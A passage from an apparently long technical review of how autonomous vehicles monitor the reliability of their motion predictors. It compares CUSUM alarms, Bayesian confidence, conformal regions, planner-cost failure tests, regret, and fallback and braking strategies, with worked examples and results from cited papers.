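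They tested it on the Shifts dataset, where the unfamiliar scenes come from new cities and from rain, sleet and snow. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random unfamiliar scene a higher score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50 percent. Their score reached 71 percent, but the forecast's loss, which measures how badly the forecast fitted the second half, reached only 51 percent. This may be because the predictor did about as well in many of the unfamiliar scenes as in familiar ones, in which case a monitor based on errors would be correct not to raise an alarm. Their score cannot directly replace CUSUM, because it judges each scene separately and does not accumulate evidence.

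### How the researchers made the predictors fail

Measuring a delay requires knowing exactly when the failure began, which is rarely clear from recorded traffic. All three papers therefore create failures with an attack on the predictor, which searches for small changes to a vehicle's recorded path that make the forecast as wrong as possible while keeping the motion physically plausible. In the 2026 paper, the changes averaged half a metre and never exceeded one metre, yet they raised ADE from 1.17 to 2.89 metres on average. Guo and Su present these changes as stand-ins for the effects of hazards such as snow, faulty sensors and vehicles cutting in.

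The size of the failure varies between tests. In the 2025 paper, GRIP++'s ADE rose by 262 percent on ApolloScape but by only 27 percent in the mildest case. In the reference run, errors during the failure are six times their normal size. A small rise is harder to detect than a sudden U-turn, so these tests may understate how quickly CUSUM would respond to a large failure. However, the artificial failures last until the alarm goes off, while a real one may last only a few seconds.

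Guo and colleagues' error figures are also inconsistent. For GRIP++ on NGSIM, they report a root mean squared error of 1.23 metres and an ADE of 4.35, but root mean squared error can't be smaller than ADE for the same forecasts. At least one of these figures must use different units or a different calculation.

Natural changes may be harder to detect than artificial ones. The IGMM detector looks for unusual values inside the predictor's network. It had an AUROC of 78 to 81 percent on the artificial failures in the 2025 paper, but only 57 percent on the new cities and weather that De Vita and colleagues used. The two tests also used different data and predictors, so we can't attribute the gap to the type of failure alone. No one has reported how CUSUM performs on natural failures with known starting times.

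A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Mode-aware CUSUM reached an AUROC of 93 percent with GRIP++, but failures were rare, so its average precision (roughly the share of alarms that are real across all thresholds) was 11 percent. In the 2026 comparison, a threshold low enough to catch 95 percent of failures also flagged 36 percent of normal cases on the motorway and 51 percent in Beijing traffic.

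### A newer detector and longer delays

The 2026 paper replaces the likelihood ratio with a comparison that needs no model of the errors the predictor makes when it fails. It pairs consecutive errors, measures how much recent pairs differ from normal ones, and adds up the excess as CUSUM does. Using pairs lets the detector respond when the modes start to switch at a different rate, even if the errors stay the same size.

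Its delay was 17.5 steps, compared with 26.9 for mode-aware CUSUM and 36.2 for the first paper's test. These delays are much longer than the earlier ones. At two frames per second, 26.9 steps is more than 13 seconds. The paper gives the mean time to false alarm as about 2, which is presumably a base-ten logarithm, as in the 2025 results, and would mean 100 steps. If so, mode-aware CUSUM was slower here than in the earlier simulations even though it raised false alarms about twenty times as often. The delays evidently depend heavily on the errors chosen for the test.

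The new detector's reported worst-case average delay of 17.5 steps is hard to reconcile with the published algorithm. The algorithm decides only at the end of each block, and Guo and Su set the block length to 50 steps. A failure that starts at the beginning of a block would therefore take about 50 steps to detect, so the worst-case average can't be as low as 17.5. The paper also mentions updates over a sliding window, which might explain the shorter delay if the experiments used them.

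When the failing distribution was unknown, the new detector took 16.7 steps to detect the failure, and a CUSUM test with an assumed shift of 2 took 16.4. The simpler CUSUM test is therefore competitive if the designer can choose a sensible shift.

### Restoring trust after an alarm

The papers' CUSUM algorithms stop at the alarm and have no rule for deciding when the predictor is reliable again. If the vehicle restarts the sum at zero, it discards the evidence that caused the alarm. In the reference run, the restarted sum would reach the threshold again on the sixth bad error, 1.5 seconds after the first alarm. Until then, a planner that relied only on the sum would treat the predictor as working normally.

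Letting the sum continue has the opposite problem. After a one-minute failure with errors of 3, the sum would be 240 and would need four minutes of good forecasts to return to zero, while Nakamura and Bansal's belief would pass 50 percent again after three.

Capping the sum would shorten the recovery without delaying the first alarm. With a cap of 6 in the reference run, the sum would drop below the threshold after three good forecasts and reach zero after twelve, however long the failure had lasted. None of the three papers tests a cap or connects the alarm to a planner. Guo and colleagues propose several alarm levels as future work, which would let a vehicle respond mildly to weak evidence and more strongly as the sum grows.

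## Counting only the errors that affect the vehicle's plan

Suppose a predictor forecasts that a car in the next lane will go straight. If the car instead turns away from the autonomous vehicle, the error may be several metres and do no harm, but if it drifts towards the vehicle's lane, an error of one metre can be enough for a collision. An alarm based on accumulated raw error would react more strongly to the harmless turn. Some researchers therefore measure how an error affects the vehicle's plan.

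### The weak link between displacement error and driving quality

Da and colleagues found a weak relation between average displacement error (ADE) and driving performance, and its direction was unexpected. For three neural predictors, the correlation between accuracy and the overall driving score was between −0.34 and −0.40, so the vehicle drove slightly worse where forecasts were better. One possible reason is that other cars move fast on open roads, which makes errors in metres large, even though driving there is easy for the vehicle. ADE had almost no correlation with collisions.

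The planner also matters. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) ran several predictors in 50 simulated scenes where the vehicle's path conflicted with someone else's. They used a simple planner that considers only the most probable forecast path, and a contingency planner that prepares for several. The predictors included MTR, a large neural predictor, and MTR-Mini, a version with 86 percent fewer parameters.

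| Forecasts | Simple planner: collisions | Simple planner: score | Contingency planner: collisions | Contingency planner: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 12% | 0.75 | 2% | 0.88 |
| MTR | 12% | 0.70 | 8% | 0.82 |
| MTR-Mini | 16% | 0.70 | 2% | 0.85 |
| Simple motion formulas | 18% | 0.70 | 4% | 0.75 |

Each scene accounts for two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. But the simple planner collided in six scenes even with perfect forecasts. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that perfect forecasts did not improve existing planners. In one scene, a planner hit a pedestrian when given perfect forecasts but avoided the pedestrian when using its own inaccurate ones.

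However, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) reports that within one family of models, more training computation both improved forecasts and reduced driving failures. ADE may therefore track progress within a family but still rank different predictors badly. Either way, a vehicle can't use an average over many scenes to identify which of its current errors matter.

### A test on the planner's cost

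*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) presents a test that detects predictor failures during driving. The test uses the planner's cost, a number that is higher for less safe or less comfortable outcomes. In the paper, this cost combines seven terms, including time to collision, distance to other road users, progress and comfort.

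The predictor supplies many sampled futures for each road user, and each sample gives a predicted cost for the vehicle's plan at each future moment. When that moment arrives, the vehicle calculates the cost again from where everyone actually is. It raises an alarm if this observed cost $c^*$ is unusually high compared with the $M$ predicted costs:

$$c^*\ \ge\ \hat c_{(M-n)},$$

where $\hat c_{(M-n)}$ is the predicted cost with rank $M-n$, counting from the smallest. With $n=0$, the observed cost must be at least as high as every sample.

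A car that unexpectedly turns towards the vehicle raises the cost and triggers the alarm, while a car that turns away lowers it. If the predictor had forecast the dangerous turn, the predicted costs would have been high too, so the alarm would not have gone off. The vehicle can make its first check one time step after the forecast. The planner has already calculated the predicted costs, so the test itself takes less than 0.1 milliseconds.

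### What the guarantee covers

The designer chooses a share $p$, such as 5 percent, and wants an alarm when the observed cost is in the top $p$ of the predictor's cost distribution. The vehicle has only samples from that distribution, so it can misjudge where the top 5 percent begins. Farid and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{false alarm})\ \le\ \sum_{i=0}^{n}\binom{M}{i}p^i(1-p)^{M-i},$$

and that the probability of a missed alarm is at most one minus this sum.

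With 59 samples and $n=0$, a false alarm requires that none of the samples fell in the top 5 percent, which has a probability of $0.95^{59}$, or 4.8 percent. But the limit on missed alarms is then 95.2 percent. With $n=6$, the limit on missed alarms falls to 2.7 percent and the limit on false alarms rises to 97.3 percent. The two limits always add up to 100 percent, so the designer can make only one small. Farid and colleagues regard this as a weakness of their proof, not of the test, which did better than the limits in practice.

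The guarantee covers only sampling error, so it does not limit how often a working predictor triggers an alarm. Even when the forecast distribution is exactly right, the observed cost has a 1 in 60 chance of being the highest of 60, by the counting argument used in conformal prediction. A vehicle that checks one car twice a second would then raise an alarm about every 30 seconds. Farid and colleagues suggest requiring several high costs before raising an alarm, but they did not test this.

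### Results on labelled traffic

Farid and colleagues tested the method with Trajectron++ on 260 scenarios from nuPlan. They inspected plots of 2,568 forecasts and marked 3.5 percent as having errors that affected the vehicle's plan. The table shows each method's results at its best threshold and its AUROC for separating harmful errors from harmless cases.

| Method | What it checks | AUROC | False alarms | Missed |
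|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost test | Observed cost against predicted costs | 0.946 | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Partial degradation test | Rise in cost over some time steps | 0.932 | 18.5% | 5.8% |
| Uniform degradation test | Rise in average cost | 0.912 | 10.6% | 11.5% |
| Time to collision | Collision soon at constant velocity | 0.864 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
| Reachability | Collision possible with a worst-case driver | 0.862 | 23.7% | 7.2% |
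| Likelihood | Actual position improbable under the forecast | 0.693 | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The likelihood test, which is the closest to a monitor of raw error, did worst by a wide margin. The two degradation tests use the same costs as the cost test and performed nearly as well. Scoring the cost therefore mattered more than the exact rule applied to it.

Because harmful errors were rare, most alarms from even the best test were false. At these rates, that test would catch about 83 of the 90 harmful errors and raise about 210 false alarms. The likelihood test would catch 68 and raise more than 1,100 false alarms.

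A designer without labelled data has to set the threshold from the formula. When Farid and colleagues set it to miss at most 5 percent, the test missed 13.9 percent of the errors they had marked as harmful. Those errors did not match the top 5 percent of costs, and the best threshold corresponded to roughly the top 35 percent.

The test also depends on the predictor's reported spread. The test missed some wrong forecasts because their spread was so wide that it treated a high cost as normal. Some false alarms came from narrow forecasts for cars that were very close.

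### Regret

Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, compare what the vehicle did with the best it could have done if it had known what everyone else would do. If $\mathbf u_H$ is what the other road users did, $\mathbf u_R$ is what the vehicle did and $R$ is the planner's reward, then

$$\text{regret}=\max_{\mathbf u}R(\mathbf u,\mathbf u_H)-R(\mathbf u_R,\mathbf u_H).$$

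The regret is zero if the vehicle did the best thing anyway, however wrong the forecast was.

Rewards are hard to compare between scenes. In one simulated scene, the vehicle expected a stopped truck to pull away, changed lanes and collided, with a regret of 11.4. In another, it swerved sharply at an intersection to avoid nearby traffic, with a slightly higher regret of 11.7. Nakamura and colleagues therefore convert the rewards into probabilities, using the same Boltzmann formula that the drone used to model people's choices, and subtract the probabilities. The regret becomes 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

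Regret is used after a drive because computing it requires knowing what the other road users did over the whole planned period and searching through the vehicle's alternatives. Nakamura and colleagues leave its use in a live monitor to future research.

The calculation also holds other road users' actions fixed, although a driver might have acted differently if the vehicle had braked. And it assumes that the planner makes the best use of its forecasts. The simple planner that collided in 12 percent of scenes even with perfect forecasts would probably have had high regret in those scenes.

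### Two errors of equal size

In this made-up example, the vehicle is about to pass a car in the lane to its left. The predictor forecasts a gap of 4 metres between their centres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The penalty is $(6-\text{gap})^2$ for gaps below 6 metres and zero for larger ones. The vehicle can stay on its line or move one metre to the right, which adds 4 to the penalty. Reward is minus the penalty. The vehicle stays on its line because that has the lower penalty under the forecast. The top 5 percent of predicted penalties begins at 8.0.

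The second column shows how Nakamura and Bansal's belief, which scores raw error, would respond with a lowest confidence of 0.03.

| Where the other car is, compared with the forecast | Odds of failure multiplied by | Observed cost | Cost test | Regret | Regret as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m towards the vehicle | 13.6 | 12.25 | Alarm | 2 | 0.76 |
| 1.5 m away from it | 13.6 | 0.25 | No alarm | 0 | 0 |
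| 1 m towards it | 1.2 | 9 | Alarm | 1 | 0.46 |
| 3 m away from it | 6.6 million | 0 | No alarm | 0 | 0 |

The belief changes by the same amount for both 1.5-metre errors, while the cost test and regret distinguish between them. The last two rows illustrate the original objection, because the belief barely changes for the one-metre error that brings the cars closer but changes enormously for the three-metre error that moves them apart.

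### Ranking failures and retraining on them

Nakamura and colleagues ranked 96 simulated drives, each 20 seconds long, by average regret and treated the top 20 as failures. Only 35 percent of these were also among the 20 drives with the highest ADE. In one drive with a high ADE, the predictor kept forecasting a lane change by a car too far away to affect the vehicle's plan.

Farid and colleagues' test flagged all 96 drives. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the simulated traffic differed so much from the predictor's training data that the predicted costs were badly wrong. The length of the drives may also have contributed. If a single alarm flags a drive, and a working predictor has a 5 percent chance of triggering one at each half-second check, the test would flag 87 percent of drives even when the predictor was working.

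They then retrained part of the predictor on different sets of drives and tested it on held-out drives. The table gives the results for those with high regret.

| Drives used for retraining | ADE | Collision cost | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 10.8 | 0.034 |
| 20 with the lowest regret | 0.386 | 7.5 | 0.019 |
| 20 chosen at random | 0.366 | 7.2 | 0.016 |
| 20 with the highest regret | 0.333 | 3.8 | 0.016 |
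| All 76 available | 0.326 | 1.2 | 0.013 |

Retraining on the 20 high-regret drives cut the collision cost by 65 percent, about twice the reduction from 20 random drives. It also cut regret by 53 percent, but retraining on the random drives cut regret just as much. The last two rows differ by only 2 percent in ADE but by a factor of three in collision cost. The test included only three high-regret drives, so these figures are a weak basis for predicting the gain on a real fleet.

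The training objective also affected the results. The original objective penalised forecasts that collided with the vehicle's own path. When Nakamura and colleagues kept the full original objective during retraining, the collision cost rose to 34 percent above its starting value. Many of the high-regret drives contained real collisions, and the penalty discouraged the predictor from learning to forecast them.

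### Monitors that read a network's internal state

A monitor can also look for signs of failure in a network's internal state. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents one that estimates collision risk for planners that turn sensor data directly into a path. Such monitors can predict failures, but that alone does not show that access to the internal state is useful.

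Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this on VAD, a planner of that type. They trained one small monitor on 512 internal numbers, another on 24 simple ones, and a third on both sets. Of the 24 simple numbers, nine describe the vehicle's own state, such as its speed, three give the driving command, such as "turn left", and twelve describe the planned path. The table gives the AUROC for three definitions of failure.

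| Failure | Internal state | Simple facts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned path more than 2 m from the human driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Planned path comes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |

Adding the internal state to the simple facts brought no measurable gain. Without the planned path, speed, the other facts about the vehicle's own state and the command scored only 0.753 on a similar definition of failure, compared with 0.844 for the internal state. The third row is the most relevant to prediction failures, and neither monitor did well there.

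Some of the high scores come from easy distinctions. The driving command alone scored 0.795 at predicting whether the planned path would point in the wrong direction, because such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. The audit covered a planner and a mapping network on recorded data, so a monitor inside a predictor of other road users might add more, but it would still have to outperform simple facts such as the driving command.

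Internal signs of danger may also come too late. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined networks that drive simulated cars. The vehicle they were about to hit stood out clearly in their internal state only in the last second before the collision. By then, a car travelling at 21 metres per second could not stop in time even with full braking. When the researchers altered the networks' internal forecasts of other cars, the plan changed in 113 of 181 cases and did not visibly change in the other 68.

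### When the plan changes

If a monitor ignores harmless errors, the vehicle may keep relying on a failing predictor. In the made-up example, the car that ended up three metres further away was six standard deviations from its forecast, yet the cost test raised no alarm. If the vehicle then decides to move into the space the car has left, it will rely on the same predictor's next forecast, and the cost test can respond only once the new plan is under way. Similarly, many forecasts can fail without affecting the plan of a vehicle waiting at a red light, which can then set off with full confidence in the predictor.

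One remedy would be to score each error against several plans the vehicle might soon choose, as well as its current one. Farid and colleagues' planner already compared 3,375 candidate paths in under a quarter of a second, so the extra calculation looks feasible. The vehicle could also keep a separate confidence value based on raw error. Nakamura and colleagues similarly suggest combining regret with a detector of unfamiliar data.

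Counting every prediction error, including those that don't affect the vehicle's plan, does less harm in a monitor that widens forecasts than in one that sounds an alarm. If the vehicle keeps a separate confidence value for each car, an error about a car that has turned away widens only that car's forecast. The wider forecast doesn't affect the plan until the vehicle plans to go near that car, and then the extra margin is already in place. With a single confidence value for the whole predictor, the same harmless error would widen the forecasts for every car.

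## How fast each method reacts and what the vehicle then does

The table compares the update rules on the reference error run, in which six errors of 3 interrupt a long series of errors of 0.5. A method reacts when its belief in the predictor drops below 50 percent, its region grows to cover the larger errors, or its alarm goes off. It recovers when that change reverses.

| Method | Bad errors before it reacts | Good errors before it recovers | What sets the reaction | What sets the recovery |
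|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayes' rule | 11, so never in this run | – | Length of the good record | Length of the failure |
| Bayesian belief with a reset step | 2 | 3 | Reset probability (0.05) | Lowest confidence (0.03), reset probability |
| Conformal region, starting at its target | 1 | 25 | Learning rate (0.05) | Learning rate, window of 30 errors |
| Conformal region, after thirty hits | 3 | 20 | Learning rate | Learning rate, window |
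| CUSUM alarm | 3 | No rule; 15 if the sum keeps running | Threshold (5), assumed shift (1) | Nothing, unless the designer caps the sum |

The Bayesian belief moves quickly in both directions because the reset step stops either hypothesis from becoming very improbable. The conformal region can widen after a single miss, but it narrows slowly because each miss moves the adjusted rate nine times as far as a hit moves it back, and large errors stay in the window for 15 seconds. The CUSUM statistic has a lower limit but no upper limit, so it can take a long time to fall after a long failure.

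We can't rank the methods by these counts, because their settings allow different false-alarm rates. The Bayesian belief and the CUSUM alarm would each react wrongly to a calibrated predictor about once every eight minutes per car. The conformal region is designed to miss one forecast in ten, or one every five seconds, so it also grows and shrinks in ordinary driving.

### What half a second costs

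Each extra observation before the reaction adds half a second of driving at full speed. The table shows the effect of this delay when the vehicle brakes at 7 m/s², the limit on Uber's test car. The fourth column is for a vehicle that had exactly enough room to stop at that rate but started braking one step late. The last column is for a vehicle that also started one step late but would otherwise have had room to stop gently, at 4 m/s².

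| Speed | Braking distance at 7 m/s² | Extra distance per step | Impact speed with no room to spare | Braking now needed instead of 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 7 m | 5 m | 8.4 m/s | 6.7 m/s² |
| 20 m/s | 29 m | 10 m | 11.8 m/s | 5.0 m/s² |
| 30 m/s | 64 m | 15 m | 14.5 m/s | 4.6 m/s² |

A vehicle with no room to spare hits the obstacle hard at any of these speeds, while one with room for a gentle stop only has to brake harder. The increase in braking is smallest at high speed, where the distance covered in half a second is a small part of the stopping distance.

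Excluding plain Bayes' rule, the fastest and slowest methods in the run react two steps apart, or 20 metres at 20 m/s. The choice of what to score can matter more, because a monitor that waits to score a complete three-second forecast gets its first error measurement only after six steps, or 60 metres.

### When to trust the predictor again

A vehicle that regains confidence slowly stays overly cautious long after each failure has ended. While its confidence is low, it drives much like a vehicle that always guards against the worst case. In the roundabout tests by Tian and colleagues, when other drivers were cooperative, the worst-case monitor took over about five times as often as the monitor that could regain confidence.

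But a driver who does something odd may look normal for a second and then do something odd again. Suppose the Bayesian belief is updated with three errors of 3, two of 0.5 and then another 3. The forecast is 4.8 times its normal width after the first three errors and 1.3 times after the two small ones, so the vehicle is planning with a narrow forecast when the second odd move begins. Because the belief hasn't fully recovered, the next large error widens the forecast to 3.1 times its normal width, compared with 1.2 times after the very first error. The conformal region would stay wide throughout the gap. A CUSUM restarted at zero after its alarm would need three more large errors to raise another alarm.

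The better choice depends on how often large errors return after a lull, which seems to vary by road. Guo and Su found that errors switched between their low and high modes more often at urban intersections than on motorways. A second of good forecasts is therefore weaker evidence at an intersection that the predictor has recovered, and a vehicle could reasonably take longer to regain confidence there.

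Raising the lowest confidence value can slow the recovery without slowing the reaction. In Nakamura and Bansal's U-turn scene, belief initially fell by the same amount at every setting they tried. But a higher value also narrows the forecast during the failure, which is unsuitable when a driver may act oddly twice. A separate rule for recovery could slow it without narrowing the forecast.

### Graded responses

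Detecting low confidence helps only if it changes what the vehicle does. Guo and colleagues wanted their alarm to return control to a human driver in time. A robotaxi has no human driver, and the operator in the Tempe crash was not watching the road, so the vehicle usually must be able to respond on its own.

The mildest response is to widen the forecast, which affects the plan only where the vehicle's path comes near the other road user. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* spreads the forecast over possible accelerations as confidence falls. At the lowest confidence, all of them are equally probable, so the forecast no longer depends on the predictor. By contrast, Nakamura and Bansal's widened Gaussian stays centred on the predicted manoeuvre even when the predictor is wrong.

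Limits on the other driver's actions, as in Nakamura and Bansal's tube, give the planner a firm boundary instead of a probability. Dixit and colleagues' conformal planner also uses a firm boundary, a circle around each forecast position. The circle grows equally in every direction, so it blocks space beside a car that could in practice only have moved ahead or fallen behind. A tube computed from acceleration and steering follows the car's possible motion and wastes less room.

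Tian and colleagues' monitor restricts normal driving the least, but the planner has no information about where the edge of the backward reachable tube is and may steer the vehicle straight at it. Tian and colleagues suggest designing planners that take the monitor into account.

In both car studies, the vehicle drives normally until the tube is in its way, so a gradual change in confidence still leads to an abrupt change in driving. A planner that slowed the vehicle slightly as the tube approached the vehicle's path would make better use of a graded confidence value.

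### Switching to a fallback

A vehicle can also abandon its normal plan. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews fallbacks for sensor faults, mechanical failures and unexpected behaviour by other drivers. The most drastic is to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a safe stop on the shoulder, and stay there. This suits a broken sensor, but if the predictor failed for only three seconds during another driver's U-turn, the vehicle would remain stopped after the predictor had recovered.

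Switching to a simpler predictor would be less disruptive. A formula that assumes constant speed and heading avoids a neural network's stranger mistakes, but it also fails in the parked-car example because it predicts that a stationary car will stay still.

*AutoAgent0* (2026) presents a driving system with a stepped fallback. An existing driving network proposes paths, and a rule-based checker scores them for collisions, time to collision, lane keeping and progress. If no proposal passes, a model that interprets images and text picks a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, passing an obstacle or reversing. The checker then tests the resulting path, and if it fails, the system revises it or tries another manoeuvre. If the system finds no acceptable path, the vehicle may stop.

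In simulation, this fallback raised the driving scores and success rates of three driving networks, mostly by preventing collisions. In some of those cases the vehicle stopped instead of colliding, and on a second benchmark the ride was less comfortable. The system responds to bad paths without tracking confidence in a predictor over time, so the results are better evidence for stepped fallbacks in general than for any of the update rules.

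A vehicle can also use a fallback too often. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, tested monitors that replaced faulty route commands with slower driving in the current lane. They tested each monitor in 108 simulated runs.

| Monitor | Fallbacks per run | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 44% |
| Checks whether the vehicle is breaking a route rule now | 30.3 | 44% |
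| Looks ahead for unsafe driving only | 2.8 | 48% |
| Looks ahead for unsafe driving and broken route rules | 5.4 | 73% |

The monitor that judged only the present intervened almost six times as often as the best one without any benefit, often because the route could no longer be completed by the time it intervened. The faults were commands such as skipping a required checkpoint, so success was measured by route completion, not collisions. A confidence monitor still has a similar weakness because it also reacts to errors that have already happened.

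### Flipping between modes

On-off fallbacks work best when a fault is sudden and obvious. Zheng and colleagues point out that real sensor faults are often gradual or ambiguous, so the vehicle may switch to its fallback mode late or switch back and forth repeatedly. They also consider on-off fallbacks too conservative at highway speeds. A failing predictor is likely to cause the same late or repeated switching, because a road user who behaves oddly will still match some forecasts.

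In this example, errors of 3 and 0.5 alternate, and the vehicle uses the Bayesian belief with the settings in the first table. One version drives cautiously whenever the belief is below 0.5. The other becomes cautious below 0.5 but returns to normal only above 0.9:

$$m_t=\begin{cases}\text{cautious} & \text{if } b_t<0.5\\ \text{normal} & \text{if } b_t>0.9\\ m_{t-1} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

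where $b_t$ is the belief in the predictor and $m_t$ is the driving mode.

| Error | Belief | One threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | Normal | Normal |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | Normal | Normal |
| 3 | 0.39 | Cautious | Cautious |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | Normal | Cautious |
| 3 | 0.19 | Cautious | Cautious |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | Normal | Cautious |
| 3 | 0.09 | Cautious | Cautious |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | Cautious | Cautious |

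The vehicle changes mode five times in two seconds with one threshold but only once with separate thresholds, and it makes that change no later than it would with one. In the reference run, separate thresholds delay recovery by one step, so it takes four good forecasts instead of three. They also keep the vehicle cautious through the one-second lull in the earlier example, though it would still stop being cautious if a driver behaved normally for two seconds.

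A household thermostat uses the same principle to avoid switching the heating on and off every few seconds. *AutoAgent0* doesn't apply this principle to its paths. Its checker uses the same fixed criteria for normal and recovery paths, so the vehicle could alternate between them if a path scores close to the threshold.

A graded response makes flipping milder but does not remove it. In the same example, a forecast that follows the belief would swing between 1.3 and 3 times its normal width from one half second to the next. The vehicle could plan with the widest forecast of the last second or two, which would delay narrowing without delaying widening.

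Zheng and colleagues describe a safety filter by Yun and Azizan that adjusts its margin continuously as the vehicle's uncertainty changes. This avoids abrupt manoeuvres, but the margin will be too small if the vehicle underestimates its uncertainty. This is less likely when confidence is calculated from observed errors than when it is taken from the predictor's own reported spread. It can still happen, because the update rules in the table measure errors in units of that spread or compare them with past errors.

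### Preparing a way out before confidence falls

A wider margin can come too late to help. For example, Dixit and colleagues' planner found no path because its regions had suddenly grown. More generally, Zheng and colleagues note that a fallback cannot prevent a failure once every possible action leads to one.

Their review therefore favours planning for several outcomes while it is unclear which will happen. The vehicle plans one shared opening segment, then a separate branch for each outcome. It drives only the start of the shared segment before planning again with new observations. Every branch has to be safe, so the vehicle can still stop if the other driver pulls out, even when it expects them to wait.

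Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s, 60 metres from where another car might pull out, and must be able to stop before that point with braking of 5 m/s². If it holds its speed, it must decide within 1 second, which leaves time for two checks at half-second intervals. If the shared segment includes gentle braking at 2 m/s², it can wait 1.8 seconds, which leaves time for a third check. In the reference run, a CUSUM alarm needs all three. If the other car doesn't pull out, the gentle braking has slowed the vehicle by less than 4 m/s.

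The vehicle also needs a rule for when to commit to a branch. As an illustration, Zheng and colleagues suggest treating an outcome as settled once its probability exceeds 0.95, which is reliable only if the probabilities are. A vehicle weighing two outcomes keeps both plans open while the probabilities are between 0.05 and 0.95. In the alternating example, the belief stays in that range for all eight observations, so a vehicle that applied the rule to its belief in the predictor would never have to switch.

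Branches protect the vehicle only against outcomes that the planner has included, and a failing predictor may leave out the manoeuvre that is about to happen. The planner could address this by always including the wide, low-confidence forecast as a branch. The vehicle would follow the normal forecast but always remain able to stop in case the wide one proved right. This would slow the vehicle less than staying clear of the wide forecast all the time, because it would have to give way only if its confidence fell. The vehicle would still slow down near any car that could pull out, whether or not the predictor was working.

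### Hard braking and the traffic behind

Zheng and colleagues warn that an emergency manoeuvre can itself cause a collision if other drivers do not behave as the planner assumes. Sudden braking is most likely to hurt whoever is behind, as it did the two motorcyclists in the Zoox braking incidents.

Suppose a car follows the autonomous vehicle one second behind, both travelling at 21 m/s. The following driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². If the autonomous vehicle brakes at 4.2 m/s², as Nakamura and Bansal's did after detecting the U-turn early, the gap shrinks from 21 metres to about 9. If it brakes at 10 m/s², as the vehicle without confidence tracking did, the following car hits it at nearly 17 m/s. Braking harder than about 5.2 m/s² causes a collision in this example.

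Detecting a failure early protects people behind the vehicle as well as those in front, because gentle braking is still enough to avoid a collision. A vehicle could brake gently as soon as its confidence in the predictor starts to fall, and brake hard only when its sensors show that it would otherwise hit something.
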